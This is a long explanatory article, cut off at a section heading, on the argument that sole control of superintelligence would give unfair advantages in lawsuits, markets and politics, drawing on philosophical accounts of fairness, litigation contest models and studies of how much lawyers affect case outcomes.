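# Unfair advantage from concentrated control of superintelligence in courts, markets and politics

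## The argument and where it comes from

The unfair-advantage argument concerns who should control superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to the argument, a person, company or government with sole control of such a system would win lawsuits, markets and political struggles that it did not deserve to win. The best-known version is a thought experiment in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August 2026. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits (the facts and law that ought to decide a case), and society would be worse off. He then supposes that everyone has such a lawyer, in which case courts would deliver justice more fairly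 and efficiently than they do today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

Zuckerberg had used the example two weeks earlier, on 28 July, in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. The op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), states the same philosophy more briefly. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, quotes its lawyer passage and objects that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion.

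The August essay makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could probably break into almost any technical system, but if everyone had one, people would use the same tools to find and fix the vulnerabilities. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others and leave the market less dynamic. If everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic than today's and would spread its gains more widely.

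Each pair compares a single holder with universal access and omits the cases in between. The op-ed addresses those cases with a blunter claim just before the lawyer example. If only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote, they would inevitably exercise a controlling influence over economics, science and politics. In the translation published by the Romanian news site Digi24, *Mark Zuckerberg, editorial în WSJ despre viitorul Inteligenței Artificiale*, the next sentence adds that even with the best intentions, such concentration would limit people's ability to choose their own future. In August he made the point more mildly, writing that if a small number of people, businesses or governments hold the power of superintelligence, or if AI itself does, everyone else will fare worse.

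Zuckerberg's essay warns generally that an imbalance between individuals and government can end in a totalitarian state, but it offers no political thought experiment like the one about the lawyer. It warns more specifically that the most dangerous thing AI companies could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were raising.

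### Superintelligence and the other terms

No system is yet generally considered superintelligent. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and announced the beginning of the "AGI era". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, and OpenAI describes it as a system that can solve human-level problems. In some fields the best systems already exceed that level. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that in August an unreleased Anthropic model made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to. But reliability lags behind ability, and a system that often ignored instructions would be a liability to a legal client, however capable it was. Gulf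 News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that OpenAI abandoned an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September because the model frequently ignored instructions.

Lawsuits, elections and two firms' competition for the same sale are all contests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A party's advantage in a contest depends on the capability gap, which is the difference between what the best AI it can use will do and what the best AI its rivals can use will do. A party has exclusive access when it alone, or with very few others, can use a capability. Some of what it gains is relative advantage, a benefit that comes only from being better equipped than its rivals and disappears when they catch up. For example, a brilliant legal brief is valuable largely because the other side's brief is worse, whereas a new drug cures the patient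 regardless of who else knows how to make it.

Contests also differ in decisiveness, which is how strongly the outcome responds to a difference in skill or effort. Economists write it as r in their formulas. If the evidence is a signed contract and an unpaid invoice, r is low and having the better lawyer helps little, but r is higher if the case depends on how a jury reads an ambiguous clause.

Access to AI comes in degrees. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has made its trained parameters public. Developers of proprietary models keep the parameters private and sell access to the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models trail the strongest proprietary ones. Both kinds need inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, and a party with more of it can run more copies or let each one work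 longer.

### The forerunner of 2015

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made much the same case in December 2015, when they launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes their interview with Steven Levy. Musk said that some people preferred many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better, especially if each AI extended the will of an individual human. Altman wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone", and contrasted this with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human.

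Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. But if Dr. Evil got the only powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it. According to an account that Greenspun (2023) reproduces in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, the founders had already argued the point over dinner and concluded that many competing systems would provide checks and balances that a few corporate systems would not. Elektor's *OpenAI*, a magazine article on the launch, also warned that a centralised superintelligence controlled by one state or corporation would hugely skew the balance of power towards its owner.

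The 2015 version of the argument was mainly about safety. It proposed countering people who wanted to use AI to do harm by giving equally powerful AI to many well-meaning people. Zuckerberg keeps that reasoning for cybersecurity and adds an argument about fairness, in which a litigant with a weak case gains an unfair advantage by having the only superintelligent lawyer, even if they mean no harm. Alexander's reply to OpenAI, that openness would let the most careless developer set the pace, applies far more to the safety argument than to the courtroom one.

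Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. But the company later sold its strongest models largely by subscription, and it didn't release its first open models of the ChatGPT era until August 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*).

### Five premises

Zuckerberg does not lay the argument out formally. Put in order, it needs five premises:

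1. A large capability gap decides contests regardless of merit.
2. Few parties would hold the best AI.
3. The gap would last, or its holders would turn it into lasting power before it closed.
4. The holders would use it for themselves.
5. Giving everyone access removes the unfairness.

The lawyer story bears on the claims about merit and universal access. The other claims are stipulated: one person has the lawyer, still has it when the case comes to court, and uses it for private ends. To draw a conclusion about real companies and governments, a defender of the argument has to show that the world matches these stipulations.

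Zuckerberg describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history, with rivals copying innovations within months, yet he calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable. Copying at that speed would make most exclusive access brief. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, could change this. Zuckerberg fears it might allow a single system to outweigh everyone else combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A two-month lead in selling chatbots is far smaller than that, and the argument needs to explain how one could grow into the other.

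The claim about motives does not depend on anyone being greedy. Zuckerberg reasons that people hold diverse values and would make different trade-offs on important issues, so any single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be benevolent to everybody. This proves less than he wants, because legislatures and courts also have to rank conflicting values, and few people conclude that they therefore serve only themselves. Voters, rivals and other branches of government restrain them by pushing back. His case therefore depends mainly on the lack of a balance of power, a state in which rival parties are strong enough to check one another.

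Such a balance might not require everyone to take part. Zuckerberg allows that several leading laboratories, with models that hold different values, could check each other. If a few well-matched rivals were enough, most people would not need a superintelligence of their own. That arrangement would protect large firms and governments from one another, but it would not help a tenant whose landlord has the better lawyer. Fairness in court would require individuals to have roughly equal access. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction further computing power to those who will pay, so two litigants could each have a superintelligent lawyer, but one could have much more computing power.

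Each premise can fail on its own, and the result depends on which one does. If rivals catch up within months and the leader gains nothing permanent in the meantime, the lone lawyer's advantage is a minor, temporary problem. If rivals never catch up and distributing weaker versions doesn't close the gap, Zuckerberg is right about the danger, but his solution doesn't remove it.

### Meta's interest in the conclusion

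Meta stands to gain if people accept this argument. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg presents Meta as the main company building superintelligence for individuals, and says that power will shift towards institutions if other laboratories lead. The line "The future is for everyone" also appeared in publicity for a Meta advertising campaign, which Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) covered in July. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta has long released open models but has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken the same approach. Under a norm of sharing the best AI widely, a company in that position would give up relatively little, and the leaders would lose the most.

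Casey Newton, who writes the Platformer column, points out that the essay's policy proposals would also each help Meta: faster data-centre construction, export controls on chips, looser limits on training data and legal protection for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Newton notes that the company plans to spend $65 million in 2026 fighting state-level AI regulation, which seems at odds with the essay's praise of dispersed power. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

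Zuckerberg's interest in the matter is a reason to check his factual premises against other people's evidence, especially where he merely asserts them, but it does not refute his argument. Some people who distrust Meta accept part of the argument. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but added that if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit. *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (Battelle, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, had also warned by July that the leading laboratories could not be trusted with the power they were gathering. Their companies have a stake in the matter too. OpenAI's founders are a more telling example because they reached a similar conclusion in 2015, when they had no product to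 sell.

### How experts rate the risk

Specialists in AI risk had put concentrated power near the top of their concerns before Zuckerberg wrote. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

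They considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030, each expert rating severity only for the kinds within his or her expertise. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to things such as democratic norms. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These four risks had the highest average severity:

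| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics among developers and states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The order within this group means little, because the 95% interval for centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. When all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included the centralisation of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

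The figures summarise the beliefs of people who were probably worried, since some panellists had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The category is broader than Zuckerberg's scenario. It combines the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, it does not require superintelligence, and a financial loss above $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, as would the end of democracy. An 18% chance of such a catastrophe is therefore not an estimate of the chance that one company comes to dominate courts, markets and elections.

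Mitigation lowered the chance of catastrophe from this risk by about seven percentage points, compared with nine or ten for the other three risks in the table. One panellist thought centralisation was perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

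## When an advantage is unfair

Zuckerberg calls the lone litigant's advantage unfair but doesn't explain why. Better lawyers, firms and candidates often beat worse ones, and few people think every loser has a grievance. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several accounts of when a loser does, and four of them are relevant to superintelligence.

Three winners make useful test cases: a litigant who hired the best human lawyer in the country, a firm that beat its rivals by inventing a better product, and a company that uses its AI to win its lawsuits, markets and political fights all at once.

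### A reasonable chance to present a case

Equality of arms is a principle of procedural law. In Europe it is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not put it at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. The principle applies to both civil and criminal cases.

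*Dombo Beheer B.V. v. The Netherlands* (1993) applied equality of arms to a dispute between private parties. A company had to prove that its bank had orally agreed to extend its credit. Only one person from each side had attended the meeting, and the Dutch courts would hear only the bank's representative. The European Court found a breach. Judges Bernhardt and Pekkanen dissented, arguing that equality of arms means equal chances to submit relevant material to the court. They thought a country's rules could treat a company's representative as the company itself, and so refuse to hear him as a witness.

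On the dissenters' narrow reading, the quality of each side's lawyer hardly matters. The court has sometimes gone further. In Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom (2005), it found a breach because the denial of legal aid left one side unable to present its case effectively against a far wealthier opponent. Such a rule sets a minimum standard of legal help for the weaker side without limiting the stronger side's, so a litigant with the country's best lawyer wins fairly, provided the opponent has competent help.

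The principle does not apply to having a better product, and for the company that wins everywhere, it applies only to that company's lawsuits. Suppose the company's opponents can file every document and call every witness, but cannot follow the arguments against them well enough to answer. Bernhardt and Pekkanen would apparently not object to such a hearing, but it would probably be unfair by the standard of Steel and Morris.

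### Equal influence over the law

The American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth. Everyone may have the same legal right to publish a newspaper, but a rich person can do more with it. Rawls accepted such differences in general, as long as the economic inequalities behind them left the worst-off with more than any other arrangement would. He made one exception, for the political liberties. Their worth must be roughly equal, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions. He called this the fair value of the political liberties.

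Rawls wanted to guarantee that political liberties have roughly equal worth for everyone, and he had two main reasons for singling them out. The political process has limited room, so people with greater means can combine and crowd out those with less. The winners also make the laws that govern everything else, including markets. He refused to extend the guarantee to all liberties. To equalise the worth of religious liberty, for example, the state would have to subsidise believers who felt bound to build cathedrals and give nothing to those whose religious duties cost little, which he expected would divide society.

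Fair value therefore gives no reason to object to the best lawyer or the better product. It does give a reason to object to the company that wins everywhere, but only to its political victories. Rawls compared citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated, so a candidate can fairly win by being a naturally better speaker. But an AI that a company owns is an asset like its bank balance, not a natural gift, and Rawls would presumably have treated it that way.

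### One good that brings all the others

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, denied that any single standard could govern the distribution of all goods. The New York Review of Books summarises his theory as two ideas. The first is that each good has its own proper principle of distribution: honours go to people who deserve them, university places to the talented, and wealth to those with skill and luck in the market. The second is that success in one sphere must not bring control of another.

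Walzer was not very worried about monopoly, by which he meant holding most of one good. He saw nothing wrong with persuasive politicians holding most of the political power. He objected to dominance, where having one good brings all the others. Examples are an official who uses a government post to get better medical care, better schools for their children and business opportunities, and a magnate who buys votes.

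On this view, a firm with a better product has a fair advantage, even if it takes the whole market, as long as it doesn't use its profits to buy success elsewhere. The advantage of a litigant with the best lawyer is more doubtful. A verdict should follow from the facts and the law, so a client who wins a bad claim by paying for a better lawyer has bought something that money should not buy.

If a company's AI really did write the best legal arguments, design the best products and run the most persuasive campaigns, the company could win in every sphere by that sphere's own methods. This would look like dominance, but the company would not have converted an advantage in one sphere into an advantage in another. Separate monopolies are tolerable largely because different people usually hold them, since hardly anyone is the best advocate, the best engineer and the best campaigner at once. A general-purpose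 AI would remove that safeguard. Some conversion would probably happen anyway, because profits from one market can pay for the inference compute used in the next lawsuit, and a favorable law can then protect those profits.

### Power that nobody has to use

Domination is different from Walzer's dominance. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) defines it as a power to interfere at will in another person's important choices, such as where to live, what to say and what contracts to enter. Interference includes removing an option, penalising it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for criticising the government dominates that worker even while letting them speak freely. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gave the Roman example of a slave who can easily outwit his gentle, gullible master. The Romans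 still considered the slave unfree because he had a master.

Companies and states, like individuals, can dominate people without those people knowing it. But power over a person must pass a threshold to count as domination. Pettit requires only that people be secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Trivial penalties may not matter, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism sometimes restrain the richer party enough.

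A better product gives buyers an extra option and takes none away by force or fraud. The best lawyer usually doesn't threaten anyone's freedom either, since a judge still decides the case. But a company that could win any lawsuit regardless of merit, undercut any rival and change any law in its way would dominate everyone within its reach as soon as it knew it had that power. This would be true even if its directors were kind and it had never sued anybody. None of the other three accounts supports a complaint that early.

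Domination requires power that an agent already has over someone. Pettit distinguishes this from the possibility that an agent might acquire such power, which should worry people only in proportion to its probability. A laboratory that may build superintelligence next year does not yet dominate anyone with it.

Pettit wrote the paper in reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or ranking as another person's inferior. Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to other people, not to a company, so any complaint would concern the individuals who run the company. Subordination also requires the people involved to notice the difference in power and respond to it. Pettit infers that either side might end it without any change in the law, though perhaps with difficulty. The stronger side could refuse to exercise or endorse its power, or the weaker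 side could refuse to submit. He concludes that Kolodny's ideal makes a much weaker case for using the law than his own does. They would therefore disagree about a sole owner of superintelligence who sincerely regretted having it and never used it. Under Kolodny's theory, there would be no subordination provided nobody else submitted to the owner out of fear or gratitude, but Pettit would still want the law to take the power away.

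### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Best human lawyer | Better product | AI that wins everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of arms | Fair if the opponent has competent help | Not covered | Unfair in court if opponents cannot answer effectively |
| Fair value of the political liberties | Not covered | Not covered | Unfair in politics |
| Walzer's dominance | Doubtful if money wins a bad case | Fair | Unfair if success in one sphere feeds the others |
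| Pettit's domination | Usually fair | Fair | Unfair even if the company never uses its power |

All four give some ground for complaint against the company that wins everywhere, but they call for different remedies. A breach of equality of arms calls for helping the weaker litigant, for example by giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer, as Zuckerberg proposes. Rawls suggested keeping political parties independent of large concentrations of private wealth and having the public bear much of the cost of politics. Walzer's theory calls for barriers between spheres, which could let the company keep its market share but stop it from spending the proceeds on elections. On Pettit's account, the state must use the law to reduce the company's power, and it can do so without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

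The accounts also differ over what would make the company's position acceptable. If it gave up politics altogether, Rawls's objection would no longer apply, but the objection about lawsuits would. Helping every opponent get a good lawyer would resolve the objection about lawsuits and leave Rawls's in place.

### Better products and better arguments

Nobody in this debate condemns a firm for selling a better product, even if that ruins its competitors, because the firm gains by making other people better off. If a customer values a new product at $50 more than the old one and pays $30 more for it, the customer gains $20, and the rival loses a sale because the customer has found something better.

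A litigant who wins $1 million on a false claim takes it from someone who owed nothing. Both sides also paid their lawyers, and the public gets a wrong judgment. The winner's better advocacy benefited no one else, so the advantage is purely relative.

The same gap in AI capability can be fair in a market and unfair in court. People allow firms to compete partly because they want the better ones to win. They hold trials to find out who is right, and better advocacy helps only when it brings out the facts and the law. A company might fairly use its AI to design a drug that no rival could match, then unfairly use the same AI to defeat a valid claim by a patient the drug injured.

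Both kinds of advantage occur in markets and in courts. A brilliant lawyer for the side that is in the right adds value by making a correct judgment more likely. Some business competition is purely relative, as when two firms' advertising campaigns cancel each other out. In politics, working out a better policy helps voters, but finding a phrase that sells them a bad one does not. Walzer's worry about conversion applies even to a firm that deserves its sales, because it can spend what it earns from an excellent product on winning lawsuits it should lose.

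### Whether AI changes only the degree

The most serious objection to calling the AI advantage specially unfair is that skill has always been unequal. Zaretsky's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Everyone Should Have A Superintelligent AI Lawyer* quotes Zuckerberg admitting this about today's courts. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued decades ago that parties who go to court repeatedly have advantages over those who go once. If society accepts the best human lawyer, it seems inconsistent to reject a superintelligent one for being better still. Anyone who rejects both is objecting to inequality in general rather than to anything specific to AI.

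The size of an advantage can already decide whether a hearing is fair. In Ali Riza v. Switzerland (2021), one side had more time than the other to prepare its reply. The European Court of Human Rights found no substantial disadvantage, because the dispute was simple and the applicant had already argued his side many times. In Steel and Morris, the court found the imbalance too great. Rawls's "roughly equal" and Pettit's "adequate" security are also matters of degree, so a large enough increase in an existing inequality can make a fair contest unfair.

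Ordinary checks usually keep human skill below that level. The best lawyer in the country can take only so many cases, and the second-best is nearly as good and available for hire. A judge with similar training can follow the argument and notice the weak step. The client who has the best lawyer seldom also has the best engineers and campaigners. Kolodny holds that inequalities of power are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when they are occasional, limited to certain contexts or easy to escape. These checks make the human lawyer's superiority all three. A superintelligent lawyer under one party's sole control could work on thousands of cases at once, and the other side would have no near-equal to hire. It might also argue at a level that no unaided judge could check, and its client might have the same lead in business and politics.

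This reply works only to the extent that the checks fail, which may happen in some institutions and not others. An AI slightly better than the best human advocate would leave most checks in place, and a judge with a capable AI might restore a check that had failed. The objection is also right about the present, since the imbalance in Steel and Morris was already unfair and came from money and the lack of legal aid.

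## A lawsuit in which only one side has a superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg's thought experiment assumes that a good enough lawyer can win a bad case. Economists test claims like this by treating a lawsuit as a contest. Each side puts in effort (research, evidence, argument), and the result depends partly on that effort and partly on who is right. *The interaction of emotions and cost-shifting rules in civil litigation* (Chen and Rodrigues-Neto, 2022) describes this as the standard way to model litigation.

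### The contest formula

The model closest to Zuckerberg's example comes from Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, who made success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault and on how hard each side fights. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, set out the formula. If F is the defendant's fault on a scale from 0 to 1, x the plaintiff's effort and y the defendant's, the plaintiff's chance of winning is

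p = F xʳ / (F xʳ + (1 − F) yʳ)

where r is decisiveness. When both sides make the same effort, x and y cancel out and p equals F. Hirshleifer and Osborne counted that match between success and fault as justice. They also wanted the two sides' combined legal costs to be low, and they found that the decisiveness of effort relative to fault determines how far a legal system achieves either aim.

For a lone superintelligent lawyer it is simpler to use odds and to replace effort with skill. Let m be the client's chance of winning if the lawyers were equally good, and s₁/s₂ the ratio of the client's lawyer's skill to the opponent's. Then

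odds of winning = m/(1 − m) × (s₁/s₂)ʳ

In a weak case, with m = 0.2, the client starts with odds of 0.25. Suppose the client's lawyer is 16 times as skilled as the opponent's. If r is 1, the lawyer multiplies the odds by 16, to 4, which is an 80% chance of winning. If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 4, the square root of 16, and the chance is 50%. If r is 0.25, the multiplier is 2 and the chance is 33%. The table adds a nearly hopeless case and a far more skilled lawyer.

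| Chance with equal lawyers | Skill ratio | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 99.6% | 89% | 58% |
| 1% | 16 | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 91% | 24% | 5% |

So whether the litigant with the superintelligent lawyer wins "even if they were wrong on the merits" depends on r and on how wrong they are. Skill has no natural unit, so nobody can measure the ratio s₁/s₂ and r separately, but a study of real courts can estimate the multiplier, (s₁/s₂)ʳ.

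In this model, the other side doesn't gain by spending more to fight back. Suppose $1 million is at stake, r is 1, each side pays its own costs, and the superintelligent lawyer does 16 times as much useful work per dollar. Each side spends until another dollar would improve its prospects by less than a dollar, so both spend r × p(1 − p) × the stake. For the weak case that is $160,000 each, the same as with equal lawyers, but the plaintiff's chance of winning rises from 20% to 80%.

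*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) reached a similar result with a more general model. In that model, making legal work cheaper for one party raises its chance of winning, even if the opponent responds by spending more. The side with the better case can still be more likely to lose.

### Whether a weak case has a ceiling

In Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula, enough skill wins any case that has some chance, as long as r is above zero. Osório and Luppi think this is wrong about courts, where even unlimited argument may not guarantee victory. In their alternative, part of what each side argues is unsound, and the opponent can turn that part to its own use. If a is the sound share of the plaintiff's arguments and b the sound share of the defendant's, the plaintiff's chance is

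p = (a x + (1 − b) y) / (x + y)

and it can never exceed a. Take a plaintiff with a = 0.6 against a defendant whose arguments are all sound. With equal effort the plaintiff wins 30% of the time. Sixteen times the defendant's effort raises this to 56%, and no amount of effort can raise it above 60%. In Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula with r = 1, the same 30% case would reach 87% at a ratio of 16 and keep climbing.

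The two formulas give very different forecasts for superintelligence, and there is little evidence about which one fits real courts. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto point out that parties decide which disputes to file and which to settle, so the cases that reach judgment are a skewed sample for testing either formula. The ceiling also holds only if *a* stays fixed. Osório and Luppi treat *a* as a property of the case, though they allow that it could rise with effort. A superintelligent lawyer might raise *a* by finding a sound argument that no human had noticed, or by leaving out unsound ones.

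### What makes skill decisive

Clear law and plain documents, such as the signed contract and unpaid invoice above, keep r low. Vague law raises r, and so does testimony, because a witness's account of a meeting three years ago depends on who prepared the witness and who asked the questions.

Much also depends on how the judge treats evidence. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) derived a formula of this type from a judge who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. In their version, r measures how sensitive the judge is to the evidence. The judge doesn't consider who produced the evidence or why, so a richer side that is wrong can mislead the judge. A judge who asked what a superintelligent lawyer had left out would be harder to mislead, but one who distrusted everything the lawyer filed would also reject its correct arguments.

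A high standard of proof protects a defendant in a different way. In one version of Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, requiring the court to be 95% sure, rather than to find guilt more likely than not, divides the accuser's odds by 19. A prosecutor whose evidence is 16 times as strong as the defendant's would then have a 46% chance of conviction, instead of 94%. The standard lowers the accuser's starting odds but leaves r unchanged, so a large enough lead could still overcome it. In another version, the accuser cannot win a conviction if the standard is high enough and both sides know what the court believed beforehand.

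Judges who do their own research narrow the gap between the lawyers. If a judge and her clerks find precedents that the weaker lawyer missed, they may in effect make that lawyer four times as good. In the worked example with r = 1, the ratio of the lawyers' quality then falls from 16 to 4, and the superintelligent lawyer's chance of winning a weak case falls from 80% to 50%. This protection is stronger in countries such as Germany, where judges play a larger part in questioning witnesses, than in the United States, where the parties do most of the questioning.

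Appeals and panels of judges protect the weaker side less reliably than they seem to. If the superintelligent lawyer has an 80% chance of persuading any one judge, it has about a 90% chance of winning over a majority of three judges who decide independently. Extra judges cancel out one another's random errors, but not an error that the same argument leads them all to make. An appeal helps the weaker side if the higher court is harder to sway, perhaps because it has more time or expertise.

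Making skill matter less does not always make courts fairer. In Katz's model, the judge weighs the merits, both sides' arguments and a random element that covers bias, politics and luck. More randomness makes both skill and the merits less decisive. With suitable assumptions, the model reduces to the formula above, and doubling the spread of the random element replaces the odds with their square root. The superintelligent lawyer's chance in the weak case then falls from 80% to 67%, but with equal lawyers the same weak case would win 33% of the time instead of 20%. A judge who takes orders from the government could be immune to clever argument and still be unjust. A smaller role for skill is desirable only when it comes from judges who understand the merits well.

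### Work outside the courtroom

Most of these protections depend on a judge, but most lawsuits settle before a judge decides them. Each side settles based on what it expects from a trial. In the $1 million example with equal lawyers, the plaintiff expects to win $200,000 on average, and each side expects to spend $160,000 on the trial. The plaintiff should therefore accept anything above $40,000, and the defendant should pay up to $360,000 to avoid the trial. If only the plaintiff has a superintelligent lawyer, the range moves to between $640,000 and $960,000. The defendant then pays several times as much to settle the same weak claim without a court examining it.

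Before trial, American litigants can demand documents and testimony from each other in a process called discovery. A well-chosen request may cost little to write but a great deal to answer. Katz notes that a litigant could make an otherwise unnecessary request to force the opponent to spend heavily, but thinks such threats often lack credibility, because the litigant would have no reason to carry on once the opponent had reacted. That objection would be weaker if the litigant's lawyer could draft a thousand requests at almost no cost.

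Lawyers also try to influence who hears the case. In American consumer bankruptcies, courts are supposed to assign trustees at random. Trustees are usually private lawyers who audit the debtor's finances and look for assets to sell. *Manipulating Random Assignment*, a study of courts covering Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York, found that random assignment was failing in Chicago and New York, and gave evidence that attorneys were avoiding it through strategic timing. If ordinary lawyers found that weakness, a superintelligent one would probably find others.

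Some of the most valuable legal work happens before a dispute. Whoever drafts a contract can choose which court or arbitrator will hear complaints, what counts as a breach and how long the other side has to object. In the formula, this raises m, the chance of winning with equal lawyers. A company whose AI wrote the contract might need no special skill in court, because it would already be right on the merits. Zuckerberg's example leaves out this advantage, which equally good lawyers at trial would not correct.

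### How much human lawyers matter

The best studies of how much a lawyer's skill affects the result use courts or public defenders' offices that assign lawyers more or less at random. Elsewhere, good lawyers can choose their cases and rich clients can choose their lawyers, so comparing the results of good and bad lawyers proves little.

*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied felony cases in Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned clients to its lawyers at random. Its main finding, quoted in the legal blog Simple Justice's *The definitive answer age over beauty* (2007), was that a defender with ten years' experience reduced the average time behind bars by 17% compared with one in her first year. The paper found no difference by law school, and some evidence that the better results came partly from plea bargaining. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker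 Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), tried to predict sentence length from facts about the case and the defendant. Adding the lawyer's identity doubled the share of the variation explained.

The effects were larger in Philadelphia murder cases. Since April 1993 the city has assigned every fifth poor murder defendant to the public defender and the rest to private lawyers appointed by judges. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Only 59% of those first assigned to the public defender still had one at arraignment, so they compared defendants by their first assignment and scaled up the difference to allow for the switching. They estimated that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%.

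The finding on life sentences is better supported than the one on murder convictions. Before adjustment, 26.2% of defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The unadjusted murder conviction rates were 56.5% and 54.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the 19% figure depends more on the statistical model. Anderson had worked for the public defender's organisation until 2004, though in a different unit.

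We can roughly estimate the multiplier in the contest formula from these figures. Cutting life sentences by 62% from a starting rate of about 26% multiplies a defendant's odds of avoiding one by roughly 3. For murder convictions, the multiplier is about 1.5. A lawyer who tripled the odds would raise a 20% chance of winning to 43%, so the gap between two kinds of human lawyer is already enough to make some weak cases nearly even. The same lawyer would raise a 1% chance only to 3%, and making that case even would take a multiplier of 99.

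The Philadelphia gap had more to do with pay and resources than with the lawyers' brilliance. The public defenders worked in pairs on a salary, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, however many hours they worked. The public defenders' clients also pleaded guilty more often (38.4% against 28.1%), so part of their advantage may have come from negotiating. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer. It found smaller effects, with public defenders reducing the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

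In civil disputes, the legal scholar James Greiner and colleagues ran randomised trials of offers of free legal help. The results varied by forum. Among tenants facing eviction in one Massachusetts district court, about two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only limited help. A similar trial in a Massachusetts housing court, which specialises in such cases, found no clear difference. An offer of help from Harvard law students also did not clearly improve people's chances in appeals over unemployment benefits. One possible explanation is that the specialised tribunals did more of the weaker side's work themselves, which would make having a lawyer matter less.

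These studies show that lawyers change results, but not which side deserved to win. Anderson and Heaton argue that a lawyer's effect on the verdict is pure noise, since punishment should depend on what the defendant did. But their data cannot distinguish a good defender who got a guilty client a lenient sentence from a poor one who let an innocent client go to prison for life. Zuckerberg's claim is about cases like the guilty client's, which the studies cannot identify.

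### Litigants who keep coming back

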